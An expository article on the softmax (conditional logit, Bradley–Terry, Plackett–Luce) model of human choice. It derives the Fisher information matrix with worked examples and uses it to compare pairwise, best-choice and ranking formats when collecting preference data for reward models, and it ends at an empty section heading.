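# Fisher information in softmax models of human choice: derivation and use in deciding which comparisons to request

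## The softmax model of choice and the reward model fitted with it

A softmax choice model gives the probability that a person picks each of several options, based on a numerical reward for each option. These rewards can't be observed directly. Economists call it the conditional or multinomial logit model and have used it since the 1970s to study choices such as whether to travel by car or bus. Developers of AI systems use its two-option version to train language models on human preferences. People compare responses, developers fit the choice model to their answers to estimate the rewards, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with high estimated rewards. The choice model's Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of answers will determine the rewards. Developers can estimate this matrix before anyone has answered, so it can help them decide which comparisons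 to request.

### Options, rewards and the softmax rule

A *comparison* puts a set S of K options in front of a person, who picks one. An option may be a text response, an image or a recorded stretch of a robot's behaviour. A vector x of numbers, the *features*, describes each option, and the reward of the option is the weighted sum θᵀx, where θ is a vector of *reward weights*. The developer knows the features but not the weights, and asks people in order to learn the weights. Under the softmax rule, a person picks option q with probability

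p_q = exp(θᵀx_q) / Σ exp(θᵀx_j),

where the sum runs over all the options j in S.

For example, suppose a person chooses among three options with two features each: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 0). These could be three replies to one question, where the first feature marks a correct answer and the second a polite tone. If the true weights are θ = (ln 3, ln 2), about (1.10, 0.69), the exponentials of the three rewards are 3, 2 and 1. These add up to 6, so the person picks A with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6.

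Adding the same constant to all the rewards multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Choices therefore give information only about differences in reward. If a feature has the same value for every option in a comparison, the answer doesn't help estimate that feature's weight.

The ratio of two probabilities, p_A / p_B, also depends only on A and B, not on the other options in the set. Removing B from the example leaves the odds of A against C at 3 to 1, so A's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a strong assumption, and it is implausible when two options are nearly identical.

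### Where the exponentials come from

One way to derive the exponential form of the softmax rule is to assume that a person always picks the option that seems best at that moment, where the apparent value of option j is its reward plus a random disturbance, θᵀx_j + ε_j. If the disturbances are independent and each follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)), then the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly.

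To see why, write r_j for the reward θᵀx_j and suppose that the disturbance of option q happens to equal t. Option q wins if every other ε_j lies below t + r_q − r_j. The probability of that is a product, over the other options, of the factors exp(−e^(−t) · e^(r_j − r_q)). Averaging over t means multiplying this product by the Gumbel density, e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)), and integrating. The second part of the density is just the factor for j = q that was missing from the product, so the integrand becomes

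e^(−t) · exp(−D e^(−t)), with D = Σ e^(r_j − r_q) over all the options in S.

Substituting v = e^(−t) leaves the integral of exp(−Dv) from zero to infinity. That is 1/D, which is the softmax formula.

The noise also sets the scale of the weights. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) multiplies every reward by a factor inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so the choice becomes deterministic as the noise shrinks. People's choices depend only on the product of this factor and the reward. A fit therefore cannot separate the two, and researchers usually set the factor to 1. As a result, a large estimated weight can mean that people care a lot about a feature or just that they answer consistently.

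The softmax formula is the same under two interpretations of its noise. According to the Academy, psychologists treated an individual's choices as inherently random, while the economist Daniel McFadden treated each person as choosing deterministically, for reasons the analyst can only partly observe. In preference data, the noise is one annotator's wavering under the first interpretation and disagreement among annotators under the second.

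The Gumbel distribution is mostly a convenience. If the disturbances are normal instead, the two-option case becomes the Thurstone–Mosteller model, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, report that the fitted model is usually very similar to the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived softmax in 1959 without any noise distribution, from an axiom about choice probabilities. Under this axiom, the probability of picking an option from a smaller set is its probability in the full set, rescaled so that the probabilities in the smaller set add up to 1, as in the earlier calculation that gave 3/4 for A once B was gone.

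According to Train's *Logit* (2009), A. A. J. Marley later showed that extreme-value noise (the family to which the Gumbel distribution belongs) leads to the formula, and McFadden proved the converse in 1974. McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, already circulating as a working paper in 1972, introduced the idea most relevant here, a reward that depends on measured characteristics of the options, with weights to estimate from data.

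### Pairs and rankings

With two options the softmax rule becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(θᵀx₁) gives the probability of choosing option 1 as

p₁ = σ(θᵀz), with z = x₁ − x₂ and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The vector z is the *feature difference*. Hamilton and colleagues recount that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952 without knowing that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players. The original model gives each item its own strength and uses no features. It is a special case of the form used here, in which each item has a single feature that no other item has.

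The running example allows three pairs:

| Pair | Feature difference z | Reward difference θᵀz | Probability of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | (1, −1) | ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41 | 3/5 |
| A or C | (1, 0) | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3/4 |
| B or C | (0, 1) | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2/3 |

Sometimes a person ranks all the options instead of picking one. The *Plackett–Luce model*, which Robin Plackett introduced in 1975, treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices. The person picks the best of all K options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. In the example, the person picks A first with probability 1/2 and then B over C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The other five rankings have probabilities 1/4 (B, A, C), 1/6 (A, C, B), 1/10 (C, A, B), 1/12 (B, C, A) and 1/15 (C, B, A).

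Hunter (2004) proves in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that the model is internally consistent, meaning that the probability of ranking one option above another does not depend on which other options are ranked with them. In the example, the three rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 = 3/5, the same as the probability of choosing A over B in a direct comparison. A single θ can therefore be fitted to pairs, single choices and full rankings together.

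### Estimating the weights

The standard way to fit θ is *maximum likelihood*: find the weights under which the observed answers were most probable. If the person in comparison i chose option q_i from the set S_i, and the answers are independent, the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i [ θᵀx_(q_i) − log Σ_(j in S_i) exp(θᵀx_j) ].

This log-likelihood is a concave function of θ, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. Finding it usually requires a numerical search, but in the running example we can calculate it directly. Suppose 60 people see A, B and C, and 30 choose A, 20 choose B and 10 choose C. The model has two free weights, enough to match the observed shares exactly, so the estimate is (ln(30/10), ln(20/10)), which equals the true θ.

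Another 60 people might split 33, 17 and 10, which would give an estimate of (ln 3.3, ln 1.7), or about (1.19, 0.53), instead of (1.10, 0.69). If the study were repeated many times, the estimates would scatter. The *variance* of an estimated weight is the average squared distance of those estimates from their mean, and its square root is the standard error. With several weights, a covariance matrix contains the variances and measures how the errors in different weights vary together. In practice, statisticians approximate this matrix from the model using Fisher information instead of repeating the study many times.

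The approximation needs a reasonable amount of data. If only ten people see the three options, there is a chance of (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, that nobody picks C. The likelihood then keeps rising as both weights grow, so there is no finite estimate. Hunter had the same problem with the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American car-racing series. Four of the 87 drivers had come last in every race they entered, and Hunter had to drop them before fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the 36 races. Because the estimate can be infinite with positive probability, Hunter warns against reading its standard error as its true standard deviation. A small penalty on large weights (regularization) keeps the estimate finite but pulls it towards zero.

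In the same racing data, the number of races a driver entered is a poor guide to the precision of his estimated strength. Mark Martin drove in all 36 races, and his estimate has a standard error of 1.05. P. Jones drove in one race, and his has a standard error of 1.57. If precision depended only on the number of races, Martin's standard error would be about a sixth of Jones's. Hunter takes this as a sign that much of the information about a driver comes from the strengths of the others in the race. But the baseline probably matters at least as much. Hunter measured every strength relative to that of A. Cameron, who raced only once, so uncertainty about Cameron's strength adds to the standard error of every other estimate. The difference between two drivers with 36 races each may be estimated much more precisely than the difference between either of them and Cameron. Precision therefore depends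 on which drivers raced each other and which difference in strength is being estimated.

### From choices to a reward model

Unlike board games, most of what people want from a language model doesn't come with a score. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation as a decision problem without a given reward function, so developers have to construct one from human data. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its responses, fit a *reward model* to those comparisons, and then train the language model against the reward model.

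*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the most common design. The developer adds a small linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's last internal state, a long vector of numbers computed from the prompt and the response together, into a single score. The vector is x, and the layer's weights are θ. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), so θ is much longer than in the example of A, B and C.

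For each pair, training lowers the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). At the true weights, an annotator who prefers A to C adds −ln(3/4) ≈ 0.29 to this loss, and one who prefers C adds −ln(1/4) ≈ 1.39. If the features stay fixed, the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu and colleagues point out. Developers usually train the entire network, not just the last layer, so the features change during the fit. Results derived for a linear reward then hold only approximately, or only for the last layer with the rest frozen.

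The reward model then replaces the human judge. The language model, now called the *policy* (π), generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization adjusts the policy to raise the average score. This alone would push the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty, with strength τ, for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it was before this stage.

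Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood becomes a function of the policy's probabilities. Developers can then maximize that likelihood directly over the policy. They need the same comparisons as before and make the same assumption about how people choose.

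### The cost of asking

Sampling another response from a language model takes little compute, while each human answer takes somebody's time. Suppose that a developer samples ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Each prompt allows 45 different pairs, so there are 45,000 pairs in all, and 120,000 sets of three. If the budget covers 2,000 answers, the developer can request only a small fraction of these comparisons and has to choose which ones. Statisticians call such a choice a *design*. The question arose for paired comparisons well before language models. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bradley Terry model* notes that a Bradley–Terry model with log-strengths linear in known variables can be used to answer questions of optimal design.

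In the running example, a careless choice of comparisons can waste money. The answer to "A or B?" depends on θ only through θ₁ − θ₂, so a developer who asked only this question could collect a million answers, know that difference almost perfectly, and still have no idea how either A or B compares with C. Splitting the same budget between "A or C?" and "B or C?" would determine both weights. It is less obvious whether that split is better than showing people all three options at once, or how the best choice of comparisons changes when one option is so much better that nearly everyone picks it. To decide, the developer needs a measure of how much information about θ an answer to each comparison is expected to provide.

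## Deriving the information in one choice

*Fisher information* is the usual measure of how much an answer helps to estimate θ. For a reward with d weights, it is a d × d matrix. For a softmax choice, its formula comes from differentiating the log-likelihood twice, and the matrix depends only on the options' features and the probability of choosing each option.

### Two definitions of Fisher information

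Suppose a person picks option q. The *score* of this answer is the gradient of log p_q with respect to θ. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer rises as the corresponding weight rises. Until the person answers, q is random, and so is the score. Its mean is zero at the true weights. Since ∇log p_q equals ∇p_q / p_q, the mean score Σ p_q ∇log p_q equals Σ ∇p_q, the gradient of Σ p_q. This gradient is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

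One definition of Fisher information is the covariance matrix of the score. Because the mean is zero, this is

I = Σ p_q (∇log p_q)(∇log p_q)ᵀ,

where vvᵀ, for any vector v, is the matrix with v_a v_b in row a and column b. If the scores of all the possible answers are close to zero, a small change in the weights hardly alters the probability of any answer. The answer then can't help to distinguish one value of θ from another nearby.

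The other definition uses the curvature of the log-likelihood. Fisher information is minus the mean *Hessian*, the matrix of the log-likelihood's second derivatives. When the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, weights a short distance away fit the answers much worse, so the answers determine θ precisely.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, remark that the equality of these two quantities may seem counterintuitive. The proof is short, and *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks* (2013) gives it in an appendix. Differentiating log p_q twice gives

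∇² log p_q = ∇²p_q / p_q − (∇log p_q)(∇log p_q)ᵀ.

The mean of ∇² log p_q is its sum over the options, weighted by p_q. In this sum, the terms ∇²p_q add up to the second derivative of Σ p_q, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. This leaves minus the covariance of the score.

### Differentiating the softmax formula

The logarithm of the softmax probability is

log p_q = θᵀx_q − log D, with D = Σ exp(θᵀx_j).

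The gradient of θᵀx_q is x_q. The gradient of log D is Σ exp(θᵀx_j) x_j / D, which equals Σ p_j x_j. This is the mean feature vector of the options, with each option weighted by its chance of being the choice. Writing x̄ for this mean gives the score and, after multiplication by p_q, the gradient of the probability itself:

∇log p_q = x_q − x̄,

∇p_q = p_q (x_q − x̄).

So the score is the chosen option's features minus the mean features. Raising a feature's weight raises the probability of every option with more than the mean amount of that feature and lowers the probability of every option with less.

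At the maximum likelihood estimate, the scores of all the answers add up to zero. Bierlaire's *Maximum likelihood estimation* points out that the average features of the options people chose therefore equal the averages the fitted model predicts. In the sample of 60 people who split 33, 17 and 10 between A, B and C, 55% chose the correct reply and 28% chose the polite one. The fitted probabilities match those two shares.

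For the Hessian, differentiate the score x_q − x̄ once more. The features x_q are constants, so only x̄ changes with θ:

∇x̄ = Σ x_q (∇p_q)ᵀ = Σ p_q x_q (x_q − x̄)ᵀ = Σ p_q x_q x_qᵀ − x̄x̄ᵀ.

The Hessian is minus this matrix. It contains no trace of which option the person chose, since the index q now only runs through a sum over all the options. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, go through the same steps to decide which images to show a user, and they note that averaging over answers therefore changes nothing. The information matrix of a comparison with option set S is

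I(S) = Σ p_q x_q x_qᵀ − x̄x̄ᵀ.

At any given θ, an answer adds the same curvature to the log-likelihood whichever option the person picks, so a developer can calculate the information in a comparison before anyone replies. The choice does affect where the peak of the log-likelihood moves. El Mesaoudi-Paul, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2020) derive the same Hessian for a single winner in *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model*. Their Hessian for a ranking does depend on the answer, because the order determines which options remain at each later step.

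The calculation needs a value of θ, which sets the probabilities, but the developer doesn't know θ. A rough guess is sometimes enough, but the matrix can change a lot with θ.

### The scores and the matrix for A, B and C

In the running example, the person picks A = (1, 0) with probability 1/2, B = (0, 1) with 1/3 and C = (0, 0) with 1/6. The mean feature vector x̄ is therefore (1/2, 1/3), and subtracting it from each option's features gives the scores:

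| Answer | Probability | Score | Probability × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | (1/2, −1/3) | (1/4, −1/6) |
| B | 1/3 | (−1/2, 2/3) | (−1/6, 2/9) |
| C | 1/6 | (−1/2, −1/3) | (−1/12, −1/18) |

The last column adds up to (0, 0), as it should. An answer of A is evidence for a larger weight on correctness and a smaller weight on politeness. An answer of C is evidence that both weights are smaller.

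The sum Σ p_q x_q x_qᵀ has 1/2 and 1/3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting x̄x̄ᵀ leaves the information matrix, with rows

(1/4, −1/6) and (−1/6, 2/9).

Its determinant is 1/4 × 2/9 − 1/36 = 1/36. Because the determinant is not zero, this single three-way choice gives some information about every combination of the weights. The matrix depends on the weights. At θ = (0, 0), each option has probability 1/3, the matrix has rows (2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, 2/9), and the determinant is 1/27.

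The two definitions are equal only if the average over answers uses the model's own probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues warn against a common substitute, the "empirical Fisher", which averages the outer products of the scores over the answers people actually gave. Suppose 20 people choose A, 30 choose B and 10 choose C. At the weights of the running example, the average outer product then has rows (1/4, −7/36) and (−7/36, 5/18), while minus the Hessian is still the matrix above. Refitting the weights would make the two matrices equal here, because two weights are enough to match any three shares, but they generally differ when the model is wrong.

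The name "empirical Fisher" adds to the confusion. According to Kunstner and colleagues, some statisticians use it for the proper matrix evaluated on the actual inputs, while machine learning researchers use it for the substitute. A developer who borrows code that squares the gradients of labelled examples gets the substitute, which also requires answers that nobody has given yet. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues keep the two quantities separate. Their algorithm estimates the error of θ using one matrix built from Hessians and another built from outer products of gradients.

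### Equivalent forms of the matrix

The information matrix is the covariance matrix of the chosen option's features:

I(S) = Σ p_q (x_q − x̄)(x_q − x̄)ᵀ.

The diagonal entries of the information matrix are variances. In the example, the chosen reply is correct with probability 1/2, and a yes-or-no feature with that probability has variance 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The off-diagonal entry is negative because no reply in the set is both correct and polite. Huber and Zwerina's *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs* (1996) includes this centring and weighting by the choice probabilities in its measure of a choice survey's efficiency. The log-likelihood is concave because its Hessian is the negative of a covariance matrix, and a covariance matrix can't have a negative eigenvalue. Bierlaire credits McFadden with establishing this in 1974.

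The information one choice gives about a change in the weights along direction v is vᵀI(S)v, which equals the variance of vᵀx under the choice probabilities. If both weights rise by the same amount, v is (1, 1) and the information is 5/36. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, v is (1, −1) and the information is 29/36, nearly six times as large. The second kind of change is much easier to detect in people's answers because it shifts the choice probabilities more. Raising both weights by 0.1 changes no option's probability by more than about 0.013, while raising the first by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 raises A's probability by about 0.041 and lowers B's by about 0.038.

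The same matrix is also a sum over pairs of options:

I(S) = Σ_(q<l) p_q p_l (x_q − x_l)(x_q − x_l)ᵀ.

Expanding the product and summing over all ordered pairs confirms this. The squared terms give 2 Σ p_q x_q x_qᵀ, the cross terms give −2x̄x̄ᵀ, and halving the total corrects for counting each pair twice. In the example, the pair A and B has weight 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, A and C has 1/12, and B and C has 1/18. The entry for the first weight is therefore 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4, because correctness differs within the pairs A–B and A–C but not within B–C. The pairwise form shows that two options contribute information when their features differ and the person has a reasonable chance of picking either one.

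When each option has its own reward and no other features, θ is simply the list of rewards, and option q's feature vector has a 1 in place q and zeros elsewhere. The mean feature vector is then the list of probabilities p, and the information matrix becomes

diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For A, B and C, the rows are (1/4, −1/6, −1/12), (−1/6, 2/9, −1/18) and (−1/12, −1/18, 5/36). Each row adds up to zero, because adding the same constant to all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fixing C's reward at zero removes the last row and column and leaves the 2 × 2 matrix from before. With features, the general formula is Xᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)X, where X has one row of features per option.

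*Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) splits diag(p) − ppᵀ into the information in whether a person picks a particular option and the information in which of the others they pick if they don't. With A as that option, the person picks it half the time and otherwise picks B or C with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The mean features of the alternatives to A are therefore (0, 2/3), and A differs from this mean by (1, −2/3). Whether the person picks A contributes 1/4 times the outer product of that difference, which has rows (1/4, −1/6) and (−1/6, 1/9). Which of B and C they pick contributes 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to the entry for politeness. The two contributions add up to the full matrix. If a developer recorded only whether people picked A, the matrix would have determinant zero.

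### Comparisons that give little or no information

One choice among K options gives information in at most K − 1 independent directions, so the rank of I(S) is at most K − 1. The weighted sum of the K possible scores is zero, so at least one is a combination of the others. A pair therefore gives information in only one direction. A reward model with 768 weights in its last layer needs at least 768 pairs, or 256 choices among four options, before the answers alone can determine every weight. The rank is lower if the options' features are combinations of each other. For example, three replies whose feature vectors lie on a straight line give information in only one direction.

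A feature with the same value for every option has an entry of zero in every score, so its row and column in I(S) are zero. In *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, shoppers choose among three shopping centres, and their income drops out of the model for this reason. The chapter keeps income in the model by letting its effect differ between centres, with one centre as the baseline. In a reward model, a feature that depends only on the prompt also drops out when every option answers that prompt.

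Information also disappears when one option is nearly certain to win. If that option has probability 1 − ε, the weights p_q p_l of all the pairs add up to at most ε. With A at 99%, they add up to less than 0.01, compared with 11/36, or about 0.31, in the running example. For three options and two features, the determinant is the product of the three probabilities times the square of twice the area of the triangle that the feature vectors form. In the example this is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/36. With the same features, equal probabilities give the largest determinant, 1/27.

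### The formula for two options

With two options there is only one pair, so the sum over pairs has a single term. If p is the probability of choosing the first option, then

I(S) = p(1 − p) zzᵀ, with z = x₁ − x₂.

The three pairs in the running example give:

| Pair | p(1 − p) | Rows of the information matrix | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 6/25 | (6/25, −6/25), (−6/25, 6/25) | 0 |
| A or C | 3/16 | (3/16, 0), (0, 0) | 0 |
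| B or C | 2/9 | (0, 0), (0, 2/9) | 0 |

All three determinants are zero, so no number of answers about a single pair can determine both weights.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses this formula to choose which pairs of language model responses to send to annotators. The paper points out that the matrix zzᵀ is large when the responses have very different features, and that p(1 − p), the variance of the answer, is largest when each response is equally likely to win. It gives the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's skill.

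One factor can rise as the other falls, because a larger feature difference usually also means a larger reward difference and so a more predictable answer. For a reward with a single feature of weight ln 3, the information is z²p(1 − p), with p = σ(z ln 3). At z = 1 the favourite wins 75% of the time, and the information is about 0.19. At z = 2.2 the favourite wins 92% of the time, and the information is at its maximum, about 0.36. At z = 5 it has dropped to about 0.10. The most informative pair in this case therefore has a fairly clear favourite. A toss-up would require z = 0, and a pair with identical features gives no information, however unpredictable the answer is. With several features, a pair can have a large z and still be close to a toss-up if one option is better in some respects and worse in others.

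### Models with separate coefficients for each category

Some authors use "multinomial logit" or "multinomial logistic regression" for a model with a different layout, in which one feature vector w describes the person and each category j has its own coefficient vector α_j. The probability of category j is proportional to exp(wᵀα_j). *Multinomial Choices and Event Counts* describes a 1975 study that used a constant and each worker's education, experience, race and sex to predict which of five types of job the worker had. One job type is the baseline, with all its coefficients set to zero. The other four have five coefficients each, so the model has 4 × 5 = 20 free coefficients, and each additional job type would add five more.

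The information matrix of one observation in this model is made up of blocks, where the block for categories j and l is p_j(1 − p_j)wwᵀ if j = l and −p_j p_l wwᵀ otherwise. This is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ again, with the baseline's row and column removed and each entry multiplied by wwᵀ. The textbook calls the distinction between the two models "purely artificial". This is true algebraically, because one can give each category a long feature vector with w in that category's own section and zeros everywhere else, and then apply the formula for I(S).

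The distinction still matters for preference data because a reward model has to score responses that didn't exist when people made the comparisons, which is possible only if all responses share one θ. A model with separate coefficients for each category has none for a new category. Software for multinomial logistic regression usually fits separate coefficients, so if a developer passed it a set of comparisons, it would estimate how often people pick the response in the first, second or third position. The name alone doesn't identify the model, since Schacht and colleagues call theirs a derivation for "multinomial logistic regression" even though their options all share one θ.

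### Rewards that are not linear in the weights

When a developer trains a whole neural network as the reward model, the reward r_j(θ) of option j is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features. DPO has the same difficulty, since its reward depends on the logarithm of the policy's probabilities. Only the gradient of each reward is then available to play the part of the features. Let J be the matrix with one row per option, which contains the gradient of that option's reward. The score becomes the gradient of the chosen option's reward minus the probability-weighted mean of all the gradients, and the information matrix is

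I(S) = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

For a linear reward, J is the feature matrix X. For two options, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the outer product of the difference between the two reward gradients with itself. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses the same two quantities to update a reward model after each comparison of two trajectories. It computes the gradient of the choice probability as p(1 − p) times the difference between the reward gradients. This gradient shrinks towards zero as one trajectory becomes nearly certain to win, and the answer then changes the reward model very little.

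The Hessian, unlike the information matrix, now depends on the answer. Write y_j = 1 for the option that the person chose and y_j = 0 for the others. Minus the Hessian is

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J − Σ (y_j − p_j) ∇²r_j.

The sum at the end comes from the curvature of the rewards. *The limited-memory recursive variational Gaussian approximation (L-RVGA)* (2023) derives it for a wide family of models and notes that it is zero when the predictor is linear. Its mean over answers is always zero, because the mean of y_j is p_j. The remaining part, called the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, therefore equals the Fisher information. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives the condition that the second derivative of the loss with respect to the rewards must not depend on the answer. Softmax choices meet this condition because that derivative is always diag(p) − ppᵀ.

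To see how much the extra sum can matter, suppose that θ is a single number, A's reward is θ² and C's reward is always zero. If θ² = ln 3, the person chooses A with probability 3/4, as before, and the information is p(1 − p)(2θ)², or about 0.82. But minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood is about 0.32 if the person chooses A and 2.32 if the person chooses C. The mean of these two values, weighted by the choice probabilities, is 0.82. At θ = 0.5, the information is about 0.25, but minus the second derivative is −0.63 if the person chooses A. The log-likelihood is then no longer concave, so a numerical search can stop at a local maximum.

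Kunstner and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. The bound shrinks with the residuals, the differences y_j − p_j, and is zero if the model fits the data perfectly. It helps little with preference data because, unless people's choices are almost deterministic, many residuals are large even at the true weights. For A against C, they are 1/4 in size when A wins and 3/4 when C wins. The extra terms still tend to cancel over many answers if the choice model is correct. Before an answer arrives, the expected value of its extra term is zero, so the information matrix is still the right quantity for choosing comparisons. The matrix is harder to estimate in advance, though, because an error in the current estimate of θ now affects the gradients in J as well as the choice probabilities.

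## How much a pair, a best choice and a full ranking each tell

Given four responses to a prompt, a developer can ask an annotator to compare them two at a time, pick the best, or rank all four. The formula for a single choice covers pairs and best choices. The information from a ranking is harder to calculate, because a ranking is a series of choices and the options left at each step depend on the earlier choices.

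### The information in a ranking

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the log-probability of a ranking is a sum with one term for each successive choice. El Mesaoudi-Paul and colleagues write out this sum for options with features. The gradient of the log-probability, called the score of the ranking, is the sum of the scores of those choices.

At the true weights, each of these scores has mean zero whatever the person chose earlier. The product of the scores of two different choices therefore also averages to zero, and the covariance of the total is the sum of the separate covariances. If R₂ is the set that remains after the first choice, R₃ the set after the second, and so on, the information in a ranking of S is

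I_rank(S) = I(S) + E[I(R₂)] + … + E[I(R_(K−1))],

where E is the mean over all possible rankings.

In the running example, the first choice among A, B and C gives the matrix from before, with determinant 1/36. With probability 1/2 the person picks A, and the remaining question is "B or C?". With probability 1/3 it is "A or C?", and with probability 1/6 it is "A or B?". Weighting the three pair matrices by these probabilities gives rows (0.1025, −0.04) and (−0.04, 0.1511) for the second choice. Adding the first choice gives the information in the ranking, with rows

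(0.3525, −0.2067) and (−0.2067, 0.3733).

The determinant is 0.0889, compared with 0.0278 for the first choice alone.

After a person gives a ranking, minus the Hessian includes only the sets that came up in it. This is the *observed information*. For a single choice it equals the expected information, but for a ranking it depends on the answer. Its determinant is 0.083 if the person puts A first, 0.069 if B comes first and 0.061 if C comes first. All three are below the expected matrix's determinant of 0.0889, because a single ranking includes only one of the three possible second questions, while the expected matrix averages over all of them and so covers the weights more evenly. A developer deciding what to ask can use only the expected matrix, since the observed information isn't known until the person answers.

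The expected information in a full ranking can be computed without listing all K! rankings. The information in a ranking of S equals I(S), the information in a best choice from S, plus the sum over options q of p_q, the probability that q is chosen first, times the information in a ranking of S without q. A program can apply this rule once to each subset with at least two members, and nine options have only 502 such subsets, compared with 362,880 rankings. The mean can also be estimated by simulation, because adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward and sorting the results produces rankings with exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities.

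### Comparing the formats

The formats are easiest to compare when each option's reward is a separate free parameter and all the rewards are equal. The information matrix of a choice is then diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, is 1 − Σ p_q², which equals 1 − 1/m for a choice among m equally likely options.

A pair therefore gives 0.5 and a best-of-four choice gives 0.75. A full ranking of four consists of a choice among four, one among three and one between two, so it gives 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.917. Asking about all six pairs separately, with independent answers, gives 6 × 0.5 = 3.

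A best choice from K options gives (K − 1)/K. A full ranking of them gives the sum of 1 − 1/m for m from 1 to K, which is K − H_K. Here H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K is the *harmonic number*.

| Options | Best choice | Full ranking | All pairs, asked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 0.89 | 6.17 | 18.00 |

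With equal rewards, the three information matrices behind each row are multiples of one another, so the ratios between them are the same whichever reward difference is being estimated. The ratios also hold when the options share features. One ranking of four options gives as much information as 3.8 pair answers spread evenly over the six pairs, and one best-of-four choice gives as much as 1.5 such answers.

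As the person sees more options, the value of a best choice levels off at 1, twice the value of a pair. This fits a theoretical result in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018), which studies how many answers it takes to rank n items. The paper finds that larger sets don't allow a faster rate of learning than pairs if the only feedback is the winner of each set. This result describes how the number of answers grows with the size of the problem and ignores constant factors, such as the factor of two here.

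The information from a full ranking keeps growing with the number of items K, because the subtracted term H_K grows only logarithmically. Most of the information in a ranking comes from the early choices. A developer who asks only for the best and second-best of four items gets 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.42, or 74% of the information in the full ranking.

Rankings have a further advantage when one option is far ahead of the others. Suppose A wins a three-way choice 99% of the time and B and C each win 0.5%. The Fisher information from the best choice has a trace of only 0.02, while that from the full ranking has a trace of 0.51, because the person still has to decide between B and C. But nearly all of the ranking's information is about how B compares with C, so the size of A's lead remains almost as uncertain as before.

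In the running example, the rewards differ and there are two weights, so the determinant is a better measure than the trace. Doubling the number of answers doubles the matrix and quadruples the determinant, so exchange rates come from square roots:

| Format | Determinant | Worth in best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three | 0.0278 | 1 |
| Full ranking | 0.0889 | 1.8 |
| Three pairs, asked separately | 0.140 | 2.2 |

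Asking people to pick the best of all three options gives more information than splitting the same number of answers between "A or C?" and "B or C?". One answer to each pair gives a determinant of 0.042, while two best-of-three choices give 0.111. With the two pairs, the developer would need about 1.6 times as many answers to reach the same determinant. Adding "A or B?" to the rotation lowers this to about 1.3 times.

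### Splitting a ranking into pairs

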